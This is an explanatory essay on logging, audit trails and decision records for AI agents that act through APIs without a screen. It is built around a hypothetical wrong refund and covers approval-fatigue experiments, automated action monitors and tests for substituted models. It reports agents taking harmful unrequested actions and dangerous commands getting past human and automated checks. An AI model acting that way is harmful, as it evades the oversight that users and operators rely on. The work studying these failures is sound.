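# Audit logs and decision traces for AI systems that act without a user interface

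## How AI agents act in software, and what logs are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions in other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and make payments, often with nobody watching each step. A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes as it runs. After an agent makes a mistake, the logs may be the only evidence of how it happened. Most software writes logs for the people who keep it running, but an outsider who wants to know why an agent chose one action over another needs much more information than those logs contain.

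### The same job, with and without screens

People use most business programs through an interface, which consists of the screens, forms, warnings and confirmation steps between a person and the program. For example, a clerk at an online shop who has to refund a customer searches for the customer's name, opens the order and presses "Refund". The program fills in the amount, shows the order again and asks for confirmation. Once the clerk confirms, the program sends an instruction to the payment service as a short message from one program to another. The payment service would accept the same message from any authorised sender.

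An agent can send the message directly, a route that more and more business software now offers. At the agent's centre is a language model, which takes in text and produces text and cannot look up an order or move money. The developer documentation for the Claude models, Anthropic's *How tool use works*, is flat about this: the model "never runs anything on its own". What it can do is write a tool call, a structured request to run a function in another program, such as "issue refund". Ordinary code around the model, the scaffold, does the running. (Some developers call this layer a harness, the word in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.) The two work in a loop:

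1. The scaffold assembles the model's input: the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, and the customer's message.
2. The model produces output. If the output contains a tool call, the scaffold runs the function and collects the result.
3. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the input and sends everything back to the model.
4. The model either asks for another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or writes a final message, which ends it.

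*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's programming agent. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so a reader can match them later. New text is normally added to the end of the model's input, and the earlier text stays unchanged. But an agent could make hundreds of calls before it replies, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the scaffold replaces the accumulated input with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. Someone who saves only the last input may therefore miss text that the model received earlier.

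An agent's final message is also limited evidence of what it did. Bolin points out that an agent's main output is often the change it made, and that the final message (in his example, that the agent has added a file) mostly signals that the turn is over. A person who reads only that message has the model's own account of the work and no independent record of it.

### An $84 refund on the wrong order

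Suppose a shop sells lamps online. Its AI support agent may grant refunds of up to $100 by itself, and a member of staff handles anything larger. Under the shop's policy, customers get a full refund for goods that arrive damaged, and the agent must ask which order a customer means whenever it could be more than one.

On March 6, 2026, a customer writes that "the lamp I ordered" has arrived with a cracked base and asks for the money back, without giving an order number. The customer bought two lamps that week, a $48 table lamp (order A-1042), which is the cracked one, and an $84 floor lamp (order A-1024). The agent looks up the customer's orders, finds both, refunds $84 on A-1024, and replies that the money for the damaged lamp is on its way. Nine days later the customer writes again to ask why $84 arrived for a $48 lamp.

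No program failed here. The order database returned the right orders, the amount was under the limit, and the payment service paid exactly what the request specified. Monitoring for errors would have found none.

### Four kinds of record

The payment service's ordinary log might hold this line for the refund:

```
14:02:11  POST /refunds  200 OK  312 ms
```

This log entry shows that a request to create a refund succeeded in about a third of a second. That is almost all a developer needs to check whether the service is up and how fast it responds, but an auditor cannot even tell from it which order the refund was for or who requested it.

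An audit log is a log that an organisation keeps so that someone other than its author can later check what happened and who did it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a glossary of security terms, and one definition in NIST's entry *audit log* is "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". NIST also specifies what such evidence has to include. Its catalogue of safeguards, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires an audit record to establish six things: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. An entry for the refund that meets the requirement could look like this:

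```
2026-03-06 14:02:11  refund created  at: payment-service
source: support-app  by: refund-agent  customer: C-310
order: A-1024  amount: $84.00  outcome: succeeded
```

All six items are present and correct. But an entry for a justified $84 refund would look the same, because this one doesn't show that the customer had a second order. The mistake was choosing A-1024, and the audit log records what happened but not the evidence for that choice.

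TechTarget, a trade publication on business technology, makes a similar distinction between an audit trail and a "decision trail". The audit trail covers what happened, when, which user or system did it and whether it had approval. The decision trail covers the evidence available, the sources the AI used, any uncertainty the system flagged, the rule that applied, and who owned the final decision. NIST's catalogue does let an organisation add other fields, but it cautions against adding too much because surplus information can mislead, bury the item an investigator is looking for, or expose private details about people.

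A trace goes further than separate entries by linking the events of one task, so that a reader can follow which step led to which:

```
1  customer message arrives
2  find_orders (C-310)               follows 1
3  result: A-1024, A-1042            answers 2
4  issue_refund (A-1024, $84.00)     follows 3
5  result: succeeded                 answers 4
6  reply to customer                 follows 5
```

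Line 3 now shows the second order, so an auditor can see that the agent had two candidates and never asked the customer which one. This is much more than the audit log entry showed, but it still doesn't justify the agent's choice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, distinguishes what influences a decision from what supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the refund case, the list of orders influenced the payment, because the agent took the order number from it, but nothing in the list favoured the floor lamp over the table lamp. A trace that records only the sequence of steps would show the influence, and a hurried reader could mistake it for support.

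Some tools also try to record the support for an agent's claims. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system that groups the raw events of an agent's session and adds labelled links from each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. In the refund example, a link should run from "the money for the damaged lamp" to evidence of which lamp was damaged, but there would be no such evidence to link to. They demonstrated the method on data analysis and coding, where there is usually a file or test result to support a claim, which is less often the case in customer service.

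The decision record, or decision trace, is the fullest of the four. It contains everything the organisation keeps about one decision, including the system's input, which version decided, what it did, and any confidence and reasons in its output. For the refund, it would include the trace above and also, for example, the full text of the policy as it stood in the model's input at 14:02. That text would show whether the model failed to follow the rule about asking the customer or never received it, perhaps because someone had shortened the instructions the week before. These failures need different repairs, but the audit log entry is the same for both.

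These records are rarely stored in one place. The shop's scaffold can log the model's input and every tool call, while the payment service logs only the requests that reach it. The company that supplies the model may hold a third set. According to Anthropic, most tool calls run in the customer's application, but a few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers, which may perform several searches before returning a response. The customer's application then receives an account of what ran.

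### What an investigator will ask

When the customer's second message arrives, whoever looks into it at the shop will have six questions:

- What did the system see? In particular, were both orders and the rule about asking in the model's input when it chose?
- Which system decided? This means the version of the model, and also the instructions, tools and settings around it, any of which the shop may have changed since March 6.
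- What did it do? The investigator needs the exact tool calls, and what the payment service did in response.
- On whose authority? Someone set the $100 limit and someone gave the agent access to the payment service.
- How sure was it? The model may have attached a confidence to its choice, a number that is supposed to express how likely the choice is to be right.
- Why did it choose A-1024?

The second and fourth questions tend to be harder to answer than they look. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was answering customers then, which instruction templates and settings were active, who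 approved the deployment, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. The bank, like the lamp shop, is hypothetical, and they do not measure how common the problem is. But their scenario shows that the cause of a bad decision may be a change someone approved weeks earlier, which a trace of a single task would miss.

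### Where the idea comes from

Auditors had a similar worry seventy years ago. Before computers, a clerk entered each transaction from a source document into a journal, then a ledger, then summary statements, and an auditor could follow the paper from either end. Computers eliminated many of the intermediate steps. Blank (1956), in *Electronics and the Internal Auditor*, asked a meeting of internal auditors in San Diego whether some of the documents they relied on as "audit-trace media" would disappear under electronic processing. IBM's *In-Line Electronic Accounting Internal Control and Audit Trail*, an early booklet for business users, acknowledged that the new machines posed problems for auditors and called for new control techniques. Haskins & Sells' *Internal Control in Electronic Accounting Systems* (1965), an accounting firm's guide, gave the audit trail its own chapter. The term has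 since acquired a demanding meaning. One definition in NIST's entry *audit trail* requires a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around a transaction from inception to results, which is much more than a list of successful requests.

In aviation, the question of how to record the reasons for decisions arose in the early 1950s, when investigators were struggling to explain the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner. At the time, only some military test aircraft carried flight data recorders. David Warren, an Australian research scientist, proposed recording voices as well. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented*, Warren argued in a memo that investigators often need to know what the pilots were experiencing and why they made the decisions they did. Readings of height and speed could not show this. The United States has required flight recorders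 in commercial aircraft since 1967.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the proposal that later work on AI agents builds on. Chan and colleagues were concerned that agents take people out of the process, so an agent could take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human noticed. They assessed three remedies: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent. The logs are meant to help people trace an incident back to its causes and to the users' choices behind it. Chan and colleagues suggested that both the organisation running the agent and the companies supplying its tools could keep logs. The organisation is better placed to show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool companies are better placed to show the effects of the tool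 itself. They presented these measures as options that needed more study, and warned that more detail brings higher costs and more intrusion.

Two years later, the idea was close to standard advice. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and after it. The paper's list of what to log goes far beyond certain inputs and outputs, and includes the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions.

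### The claim at issue

The discussion so far assumes that fewer visible interactions mean less oversight unless someone keeps logs. This claim depends on two assertions, and either could be false. The first is that people were exercising oversight when they worked at their screens. A clerk who saw both lamps on the screen might have noticed the problem, or might have clicked the upper one without checking.

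The second is that logs can replace watching the agent as it works. This has some support among developers. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's recommendation that users get a ledger of an agent's actions, which they can check without the delay of approving every step. But a ledger shows actions only after they happen, which is why Chan and colleagues treated real-time monitoring as a separate measure. The $84 had left the shop's account before anyone could have read the entry. Someone also has to read the log, and Kim and colleagues argue that as agents produce more work faster, checking it becomes the bottleneck. How well a log replaces watching therefore depends largely on whether it contains what the clerk would have had on the screen, and on whether anybody reads it before the customer writes in.

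## What oversight is lost when the interface is removed

Before the lamp shop had an agent, a clerk would have dealt with the cracked lamp on a refund screen. Searching for the customer brought up both orders, each with a picture and a price. The form rejected any amount above what the customer had paid, and the "Refund" button stayed grey until the clerk picked an order. Clicking it opened a confirmation box. The page displayed only the last four digits of the customer's card. The program recorded the clerk's staff number with the refund and kept a list of the pages the clerk had opened.

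That screen supported oversight in six ways. It showed the current state of the orders, checked what the clerk entered, required a sequence of steps that ended in a confirmation, hid data the clerk did not need to see, tied the refund to a named person, and left evidence. Some of these protections worked without anyone's attention, such as the form's rejection of a $500 refund on an $84 lamp, but the picture of the second lamp helped only if the clerk looked at it.

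When an agent calls the payment service directly, it bypasses any checks the developers built into the form, but checks built into the payment service still run. Information that the screen only displayed no longer helps, because nobody sees it.

### Salesforce opens its software to agents

Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records, turned this way of working into a product called Headless 360, which it unveiled on April 15, 2026, at its developer conference in San Francisco (PPC Land, 2026). "Headless" means that software runs without a screen of its own. Sales and support staff normally use Salesforce through a browser, but the company's announcement opens with a question from co-founder Parker Harris: "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" In the announcement, Salesforce promises that agents can use everything on the platform through an API (a set of requests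 that a program accepts from other programs), a typed command, or a tool under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing a program's functions to an agent.

Salesforce is keeping its screens, according to its guide for administrators, and much of the access that bypasses them is old. The guide counts more than 4,000 existing APIs and some 60 MCP tools, and the company opened its first API in 2000. The new callers are agents, which work out the order of their steps as they run, according to Salesforce's advice to software architects. Previously, a developer who connected another program to Salesforce fixed that order in advance. Some agents already work alone. Salesforce reports that the support agent of one customer, Engine, resolves half of all chats without human involvement. Headless 360 has since become the Headless Toolkit, part of a product named AIforce, according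 to the consultancy Atrium.

### Rules that existed only on the screen

Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026) argue in *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, a paper from PwC, that the screens of companies' accounting systems have enforced a large part of their financial controls for thirty years, mostly without the people in charge realising it. The interface often checked entries, enforced the order of steps, routed approvals, applied timeouts and masked data. The database would accept an entry that had skipped all of these controls.

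Stone and colleagues say that companies have already seen this on a small scale, whenever someone built a connection that wrote directly to the accounting system. Entries went in without checks or approvals, and months later the books failed to reconcile. They give no figures for how often this happened. PwC also sells the kind of work they recommend, so the article would be weak evidence by itself.

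Salesforce's account is more credible because the company has a commercial reason to play the problem down. Its advice to architects describes three common shortcuts: hiding a field by leaving it off the page, making a field read-only on the page, and enforcing an approval through the order in which screens appear. Salesforce concedes that an agent working through MCP is not bound by rules that exist only in the interface. In its guide for administrators, Salesforce sounds more reassuring, saying that validation rules, triggers and approval chains apply "regardless of entry point".

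The two statements are compatible because a validation rule is attached to the data and applies to every caller, while a page layout applies only to people who use the page. How much oversight a company loses therefore depends on where its developers put each rule. Neither PwC's article nor Salesforce's guides give a count of the rules in each place.

If the lamp shop had enforced its old refund limit only in the form, an agent calling the payment service directly could have refunded $500. Duplicate refunds are a less obvious risk. The form's button goes grey after one click, but an agent that receives no reply may send the same request again and pay the customer twice. Salesforce tells architects to make every tool safe to repeat, so that a second identical call changes nothing.

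The forced sequence is harder to move. On the screen, the clerk had to click on one of two orders before going further, so the clerk was at least shown the choice. For the agent, the shop replaced that step with the rule about asking, written in the model's instructions. The payment service cannot enforce that rule because it receives only one order number, not the conversation. The shop could require proof that the customer has confirmed the order before the service pays, but someone has to think of that check and build it.

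Both sources recommend roughly the same fix, which is to enforce each rule at a point every caller must pass through. Stone and colleagues add that an auditor should send an entry through the API to see whether the approval step runs, since the settings show only that it should. They say many audit firms have recently told their staff to test controls through the screen, which was sensible advice while people did most of the work there.

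None of this would have stopped the $84 refund. Entry checks catch requests that are malformed or forbidden, and this one was neither.

### Names, hidden data and evidence

Salesforce notes that when a person logs in and clicks a button, the audit trail records that person's name. Under Headless 360, an outside agent acts as a specific user, and Salesforce warns administrators that the agent can do anything that user is permitted to do. If the shop lends its agent a clerk's account, the log will name the clerk for a refund the clerk never saw, so the name is no longer evidence that a person decided to issue it. Stone and colleagues worry about the opposite arrangement, in which programs share one account and every action appears under "SYSTEM", which also gives no evidence that a person decided anything.

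An activity log can distinguish changes a user made from changes an agent made on the user's behalf. PostHog's *Are agents really killing UI?* describes how the company, which sells product analytics software, does this. When an agent makes a change, the log records both the user's account and the program that made the call, so a reader can filter for changes that agents made.

A similar problem arises when a company hides data only in the interface. Leaving the card number off the page keeps it from the clerk, but the order database may return the whole record to an agent that asks for it. Salesforce says its permissions on individual fields also apply to agents, so a company is protected if it used those permissions but not if it relied on the page layout. Stone and colleagues stress that nobody can undo the disclosure. Once the record is in the model's input, the agent may repeat parts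 of it to the customer or pass them to another program.

That last risk grows as agents work across several systems. According to MuleSoft, Salesforce's software-integration business, agents that used Salesforce data before Headless 360 ran inside Salesforce, under one set of permissions and one audit trail. Now an agent built elsewhere can fetch an account from Salesforce and then call a data warehouse and a help-desk program in the same task. Each program can log only its own part of that task.

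User interfaces also produce evidence of user behavior as a by-product. PostHog points out that frustrated users click furiously and abandon forms, and companies learn from recordings of these sessions. Agents leave no clicks or page views. Their requests look like those of any other connected program, and ordinary server logs don't show what the agent was trying to do. PostHog sells a product that fills this gap and says it tracked close to 10 million tool calls in one month, so there is at least demand for this data.

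But the agent also has an advantage for oversight. The shop's old program could show that the clerk opened the page with both orders on it, but not whether the clerk noticed the second lamp. The agent received both orders as text, so a shop that saved the text would know exactly what the model was given, though not how the model used it.

Removing the interface also makes work less visible to colleagues. Salesforce's *The Future UI of AI Is All Around You* acknowledges as a trade-off that everyone could see the old interface, while an agent shows its results to whoever is asking. A supervisor could walk past the clerk's desk, or open the same queue of refunds, and see what the clerk saw.

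### Watching a machine that is usually right

The shop could pay someone to watch the agent, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this tends to go badly. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator stood by. Designers who thought operators were unreliable automated whatever they could and left them the remaining tasks, which included checking the computer.

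Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy down figures without taking them in.

A computer can weigh more factors than the operator, and faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose answer to use when the two differ. Bainbridge concluded that where a person must check the details, the computer should decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the steps to find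 where the disagreement starts, which is roughly what people now want a decision trace to let them do.

Not all of this applies to the lamp shop. A plant operator may have only minutes to act, whereas a wrong refund can often wait until Monday. The half-hour limit applies to watching a live display, so it gives no reason to doubt a supervisor who picks out twenty refunds a week and reads each one beside the customer's message. It is a strong reason not to rely on a feed of refunds on an office monitor for oversight.

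In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that operators lose touch with automated systems but blamed the lack of feedback. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, and it gave the crew no sign that it was doing so. The plane then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. If the captain had instead handed the controls to the first officer, Norman argued, the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and somebody would have looked for the reason.

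Norman used the 1979 crash of a commuter plane on Cape Cod to show that the problem can occur without automation. The captain had become incapacitated, but the first officer did not realise because this captain hardly ever answered anyway. United Airlines had tested the same situation in a simulator. When captains feigned a subtle incapacity during an approach to landing, 25% of the aircraft hit the "ground", and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

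Norman describes another incident, in which an autopilot compensated for a serious fuel leak by turning the control wheel in front of the pilots. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Information in a log can also be available but go unnoticed. If the lamp shop kept a trace, it contained both order numbers from 14:02 on March 6, but nobody had a reason to look for nine days. Norman would have wanted the agent to remark, at the time, that the customer had two lamp orders and that it had picked the more expensive one. He also warned against setting an alarm for every threshold instead, because large numbers of unreliable alarms cause trouble of their own.

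Laboratory work supports parts of this. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied "complacency", the tendency to stop checking automation that one trusts. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. The problem therefore seems to arise when the monitor has other work to do, as nearly everyone in a shop does. Endsley automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of decision-making program, and then made the program fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. The most likely cause of the poorer grasp was the change from working out the answer to receiving it. These were modest simulations, and a later, similar experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty subjects. I don't expect these studies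 to predict how often a shop misses a bad refund, but their results are in the direction Norman and Bainbridge described.

### How much were the clicks worth?

People click through confirmation boxes without reading them, so removing them may reduce oversight very little.

The best figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, Claude Code originally asked the user's permission by default for each file it wrote and each command it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%, and neither source explains the difference.

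A high approval rate is little evidence that people approve commands without reading them, since most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve most of them too. So Anthropic ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

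| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89% |
| Stopped by the testers only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Missed by both | 110 | 10.4% |

The automated check is a second AI model that reviews each action before it runs. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

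The company was testing its own product, and it published the result to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and people guarding their own files may read more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated check still lets 11% through.

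Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

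Many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The objection is mostly right for a stream of near-identical prompts, but it is much less convincing for other kinds of screen. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and offer a real choice in terms users understand, so people who approve repeated commands without scrutiny will still read a plan and reject it.

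The experiment also could not capture how the testers' task differed from that of the lamp shop's clerk. The testers were approving somebody else's actions, whereas the clerk had read the customer's message, searched for the orders and decided what to do before the confirmation box appeared as a last check on the clerk's own intention. Even if the box was worthless, the clerk's earlier reading was useful, and an agent takes over both. The 13.6% figure is a good reason not to restore oversight by making a clerk approve every refund the agent proposes. But we can infer almost nothing from it about how often clerks who handled refunds themselves picked the wrong lamp, which the shop would need to know for a fair comparison.

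An automated check could replace some of what the clerk did. In a similar case from Anthropic's description of its own check, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent finds several jobs and tries to delete the one with the closest name. The check is supposed to block this because the user never said which job. But its input includes only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The results of those calls are left out so that hostile text in them cannot affect the decision. At the lamp shop, a check of that design would receive a request about "the lamp I ordered" and a refund on A-1024, but not the list showing two lamps. Its only basis for blocking the refund would be that the request had no order number.

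### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's stopping), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

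Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every action and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The product asks for approval by default, so beginners may approve each step because they have not found the setting that changes this. Not every interruption is oversight, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

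The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The lamp shop depended on its agent stopping to ask, but the agent did not.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, reaches a similar view from a design perspective. A colleague of his may have seven agents running in seven terminal windows, and can't really see what any of them is doing or how one affects another. Adomaitis wants something more like a control room, which would show where attention is needed and let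 a person stop the work there. PostHog's list of screens still worth building includes one for approving a change, one for reviewing the change itself rather than a summary, and one for undoing it.

I find this persuasive for programmers, but it applies poorly to refunds. A Claude Code user can watch the agent's work on a screen, wants the result, and can usually test it before anyone else depends on it. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where checking is unusually easy. Its wider data, from companies that build their own agents on its models, are less reassuring. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

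Nobody at the lamp shop watches the agent work. The customer sees only the reply, and staff see the refund only if they look for it. Staff could interrupt a refund only if the shop built in a delay, for example by holding each refund for an hour and showing a staff member the ones where more than one of the customer's orders fitted the complaint. The staff member would also need to see the list of orders the agent was choosing from. The payment service never received that list, so the shop has to save it when the agent decides.

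## Recording what the system saw and which version decided

The shop can copy the order list when the order database returns it, or later, when the scaffold passes it to the model. The two copies may differ because a scaffold can shorten a long result or drop fields to save space. Only the later copy shows what the model received.

### The full input

Suppose the shop had kept the customer's message, the refund call and the template for its instructions, but not the order list. An investigator opens the order database on March 15 and finds both lamps. That establishes what the database holds on March 15, but the model may have received something else nine days earlier:

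- Both orders reached the model, and it picked the wrong one.
- The database returned both orders, but the scaffold cut the list down to one.
- The database refused the lookup because the agent had sent too many requests, and the scaffold fell back on a list it had saved before the customer bought the table lamp.

If the order list the model received showed only the floor lamp, the model had no reason to ask which lamp the customer meant, and the fault would be in the shop's code. If the list showed both lamps, the shop would have to look at its instructions to the model or at the model itself. Without that list, the investigator can't tell which happened, and the shop may spend weeks rewriting instructions that were fine.

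*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a similar failure in a hypothetical support agent. The agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but when request limits block the lookup, it gives generic advice instead. The paper recommends that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for each part of the scaffold around it.

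For the lamp shop, a complete input has six parts:

- **The system prompt**, meaning the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The shop needs the finished text, because a template has blanks that the scaffold fills in, such as the refund limit. If the scaffold filled the blank for the refund policy with nothing, the template would still look correct.
- **The conversation so far**, including the model's earlier tool calls and their results.
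- **Retrieved documents**, such as the returns policy. A file name is not enough because staff edit policies, so the record needs a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text changes. Nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the shop must also keep a copy of each version.
- **Memory**, the notes an agent carries over from earlier conversations. A note that this customer dislikes being asked questions could explain why the agent didn't ask one.
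- **Tool descriptions**, which tell the model what each tool does. If the description of `find_orders` promised "the order the customer is asking about", taking the top result would be a natural mistake.
- **Anything the scaffold cut for length**, with a note of what it removed.

Hashes also reduce the storage needed to keep the input for every model call, including the one in which the model chose A-1024. The shop can store each system prompt once and put only its hash in each refund record.

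### What "version" has to cover

Many logs have a field for the model's name, but the same name may point to different models on different days. Google's "stable" names, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, each point to a specific model that usually doesn't change, whereas `gemini-flash-latest` moves to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. If the shop logged only `gemini-flash-latest`, an investigator would have to find that email to know which model issued the refund.

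A model name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot (a fixed copy of a model). According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has no date either, is itself a snapshot. The shop should therefore log both the name it requested and the exact snapshot behind it.

The ID of a fixed snapshot identifies only part of the system that produced a decision. Anthropic keeps a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, constant under each ID. But it may change the software around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling code, which picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The shop can't log the versions of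 components it can't inspect, so it has to rely on the provider's records for those.

The shop is responsible for the rest of the version, which includes the scaffold's code, the system prompt version, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is), any safety filters, and the version of each tool. An update to `find_orders` that sorts orders by price would put the floor lamp first even if the model hadn't changed. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a checklist for heads of security, also lists guardrail and filter settings alongside the model version.

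These settings can matter more than the weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, as a coding agent and measured how far its behaviour moved from the default setup. Three setups that a provider could legitimately use, drawn from a set that included different system prompts and reasoning switched off, moved it by a median of 4.6 to 13.5 on their standardised scale. Three altered copies of the model, one of them compressed, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. The alterations were small, so this doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant, but a record with the right snapshot and the wrong settings could badly mislead an investigator.

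### Did the provider serve the model it named?

The snapshot ID in a log is the provider's claim about which model it served, and a provider can have reasons to serve something else. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A provider may also reroute requests when one model is overloaded.

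Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues questioned models, the answers gave at most the model's family and developer, and a system prompt could usually make a model give a different identity. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but these were right about half the time, no better than chance.

More successful tests are statistical. An auditor sends the service many requests and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model or with the service's own earlier answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. It uses the probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back, and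 checked whether the average probabilities had shifted from one day to the next. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of further training. A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

They monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Nobody has confirmed what changed, and the test can't distinguish new weights from new server software. The test also needs those probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them.

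Outright substitution of one model for another seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three of them, using a program that matches a model's answers to a library of known models, and eleven failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the program wrongly flagged 3% of cases without substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven failures. *KBF* (2026) audited eleven reselling platforms with a different method and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, including Claude Opus 4.6 on seven of the ten platforms that offered it. A shop that buys directly from the model's developer can't infer much from these rates.

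The hard part is to avoid accusing honest providers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by testing which tools a model picks instead of what it writes. The test offered each model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded its choices in 20 situations, 50 times each. It told apart all 630 pairs of models. When an honest provider had added a system prompt, it raised a false alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

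But Lu and colleagues later ran *AgentProv* and five other methods on an honest service in nine permitted configurations, and every method made too many false accusations in at least one of them. Three methods rejected every audit when the provider switched reasoning off. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also found that changed settings could make an unchanged model fail. *CertClaim* instead tests the service against every configuration the provider is allowed to use, and rejects the provider's claim only if none of them fits all the evidence. With the same measurements, this cut false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. Someone has to list the permitted configurations first, so even a test of the model's identity depends on a good record of its settings.

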